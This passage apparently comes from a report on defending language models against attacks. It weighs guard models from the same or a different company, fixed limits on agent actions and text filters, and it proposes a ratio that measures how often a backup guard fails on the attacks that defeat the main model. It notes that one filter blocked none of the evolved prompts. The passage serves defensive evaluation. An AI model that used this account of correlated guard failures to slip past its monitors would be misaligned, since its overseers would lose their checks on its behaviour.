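A guard model from the same family as the model it protects seems to be the weakest choice, because very similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A guard from another company is probably somewhat better, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests the gain is modest and could shrink as models improve. Training the guard on the attacks that defeat the coupled model may help more. This is a form of what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

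Fixed limits on an agent's actions offer a clearer separation. A rule against deleting a production database applies however innocent the request looked, so an attack that hides the harm from the model doesn't automatically get past the rule. Harmful information in a written answer seldom has such a recognisable form. Text filters can look for unusual wording, but a different mechanism is useful only if it can detect attacks that the model misses. The likelihood filter in the seven-layer stack blocked none of the evolved prompts.

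Developers can test a candidate by adapting a ratio from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*:

$$
\rho = \frac{\text{backup's miss rate on attacks that defeat the coupled model}}{\text{backup's miss rate on all attacks in the test}}
$$

A *ρ* of 1 means the failures are independent in that test, and a higher value means they overlap. Suppose the coupled model fails on 10% of attacks, and a guard misses 20% of all attacks but 60% of those that defeat the model. Then *ρ* is 3, and 6% of attacks get past both instead of the 2% expected if the failures were independent. None of these studies measured such a ratio for a coupled model. The ratio would also cover only the attacks tested, so the developer would still need to run adaptive attacks against the model and its backup together.
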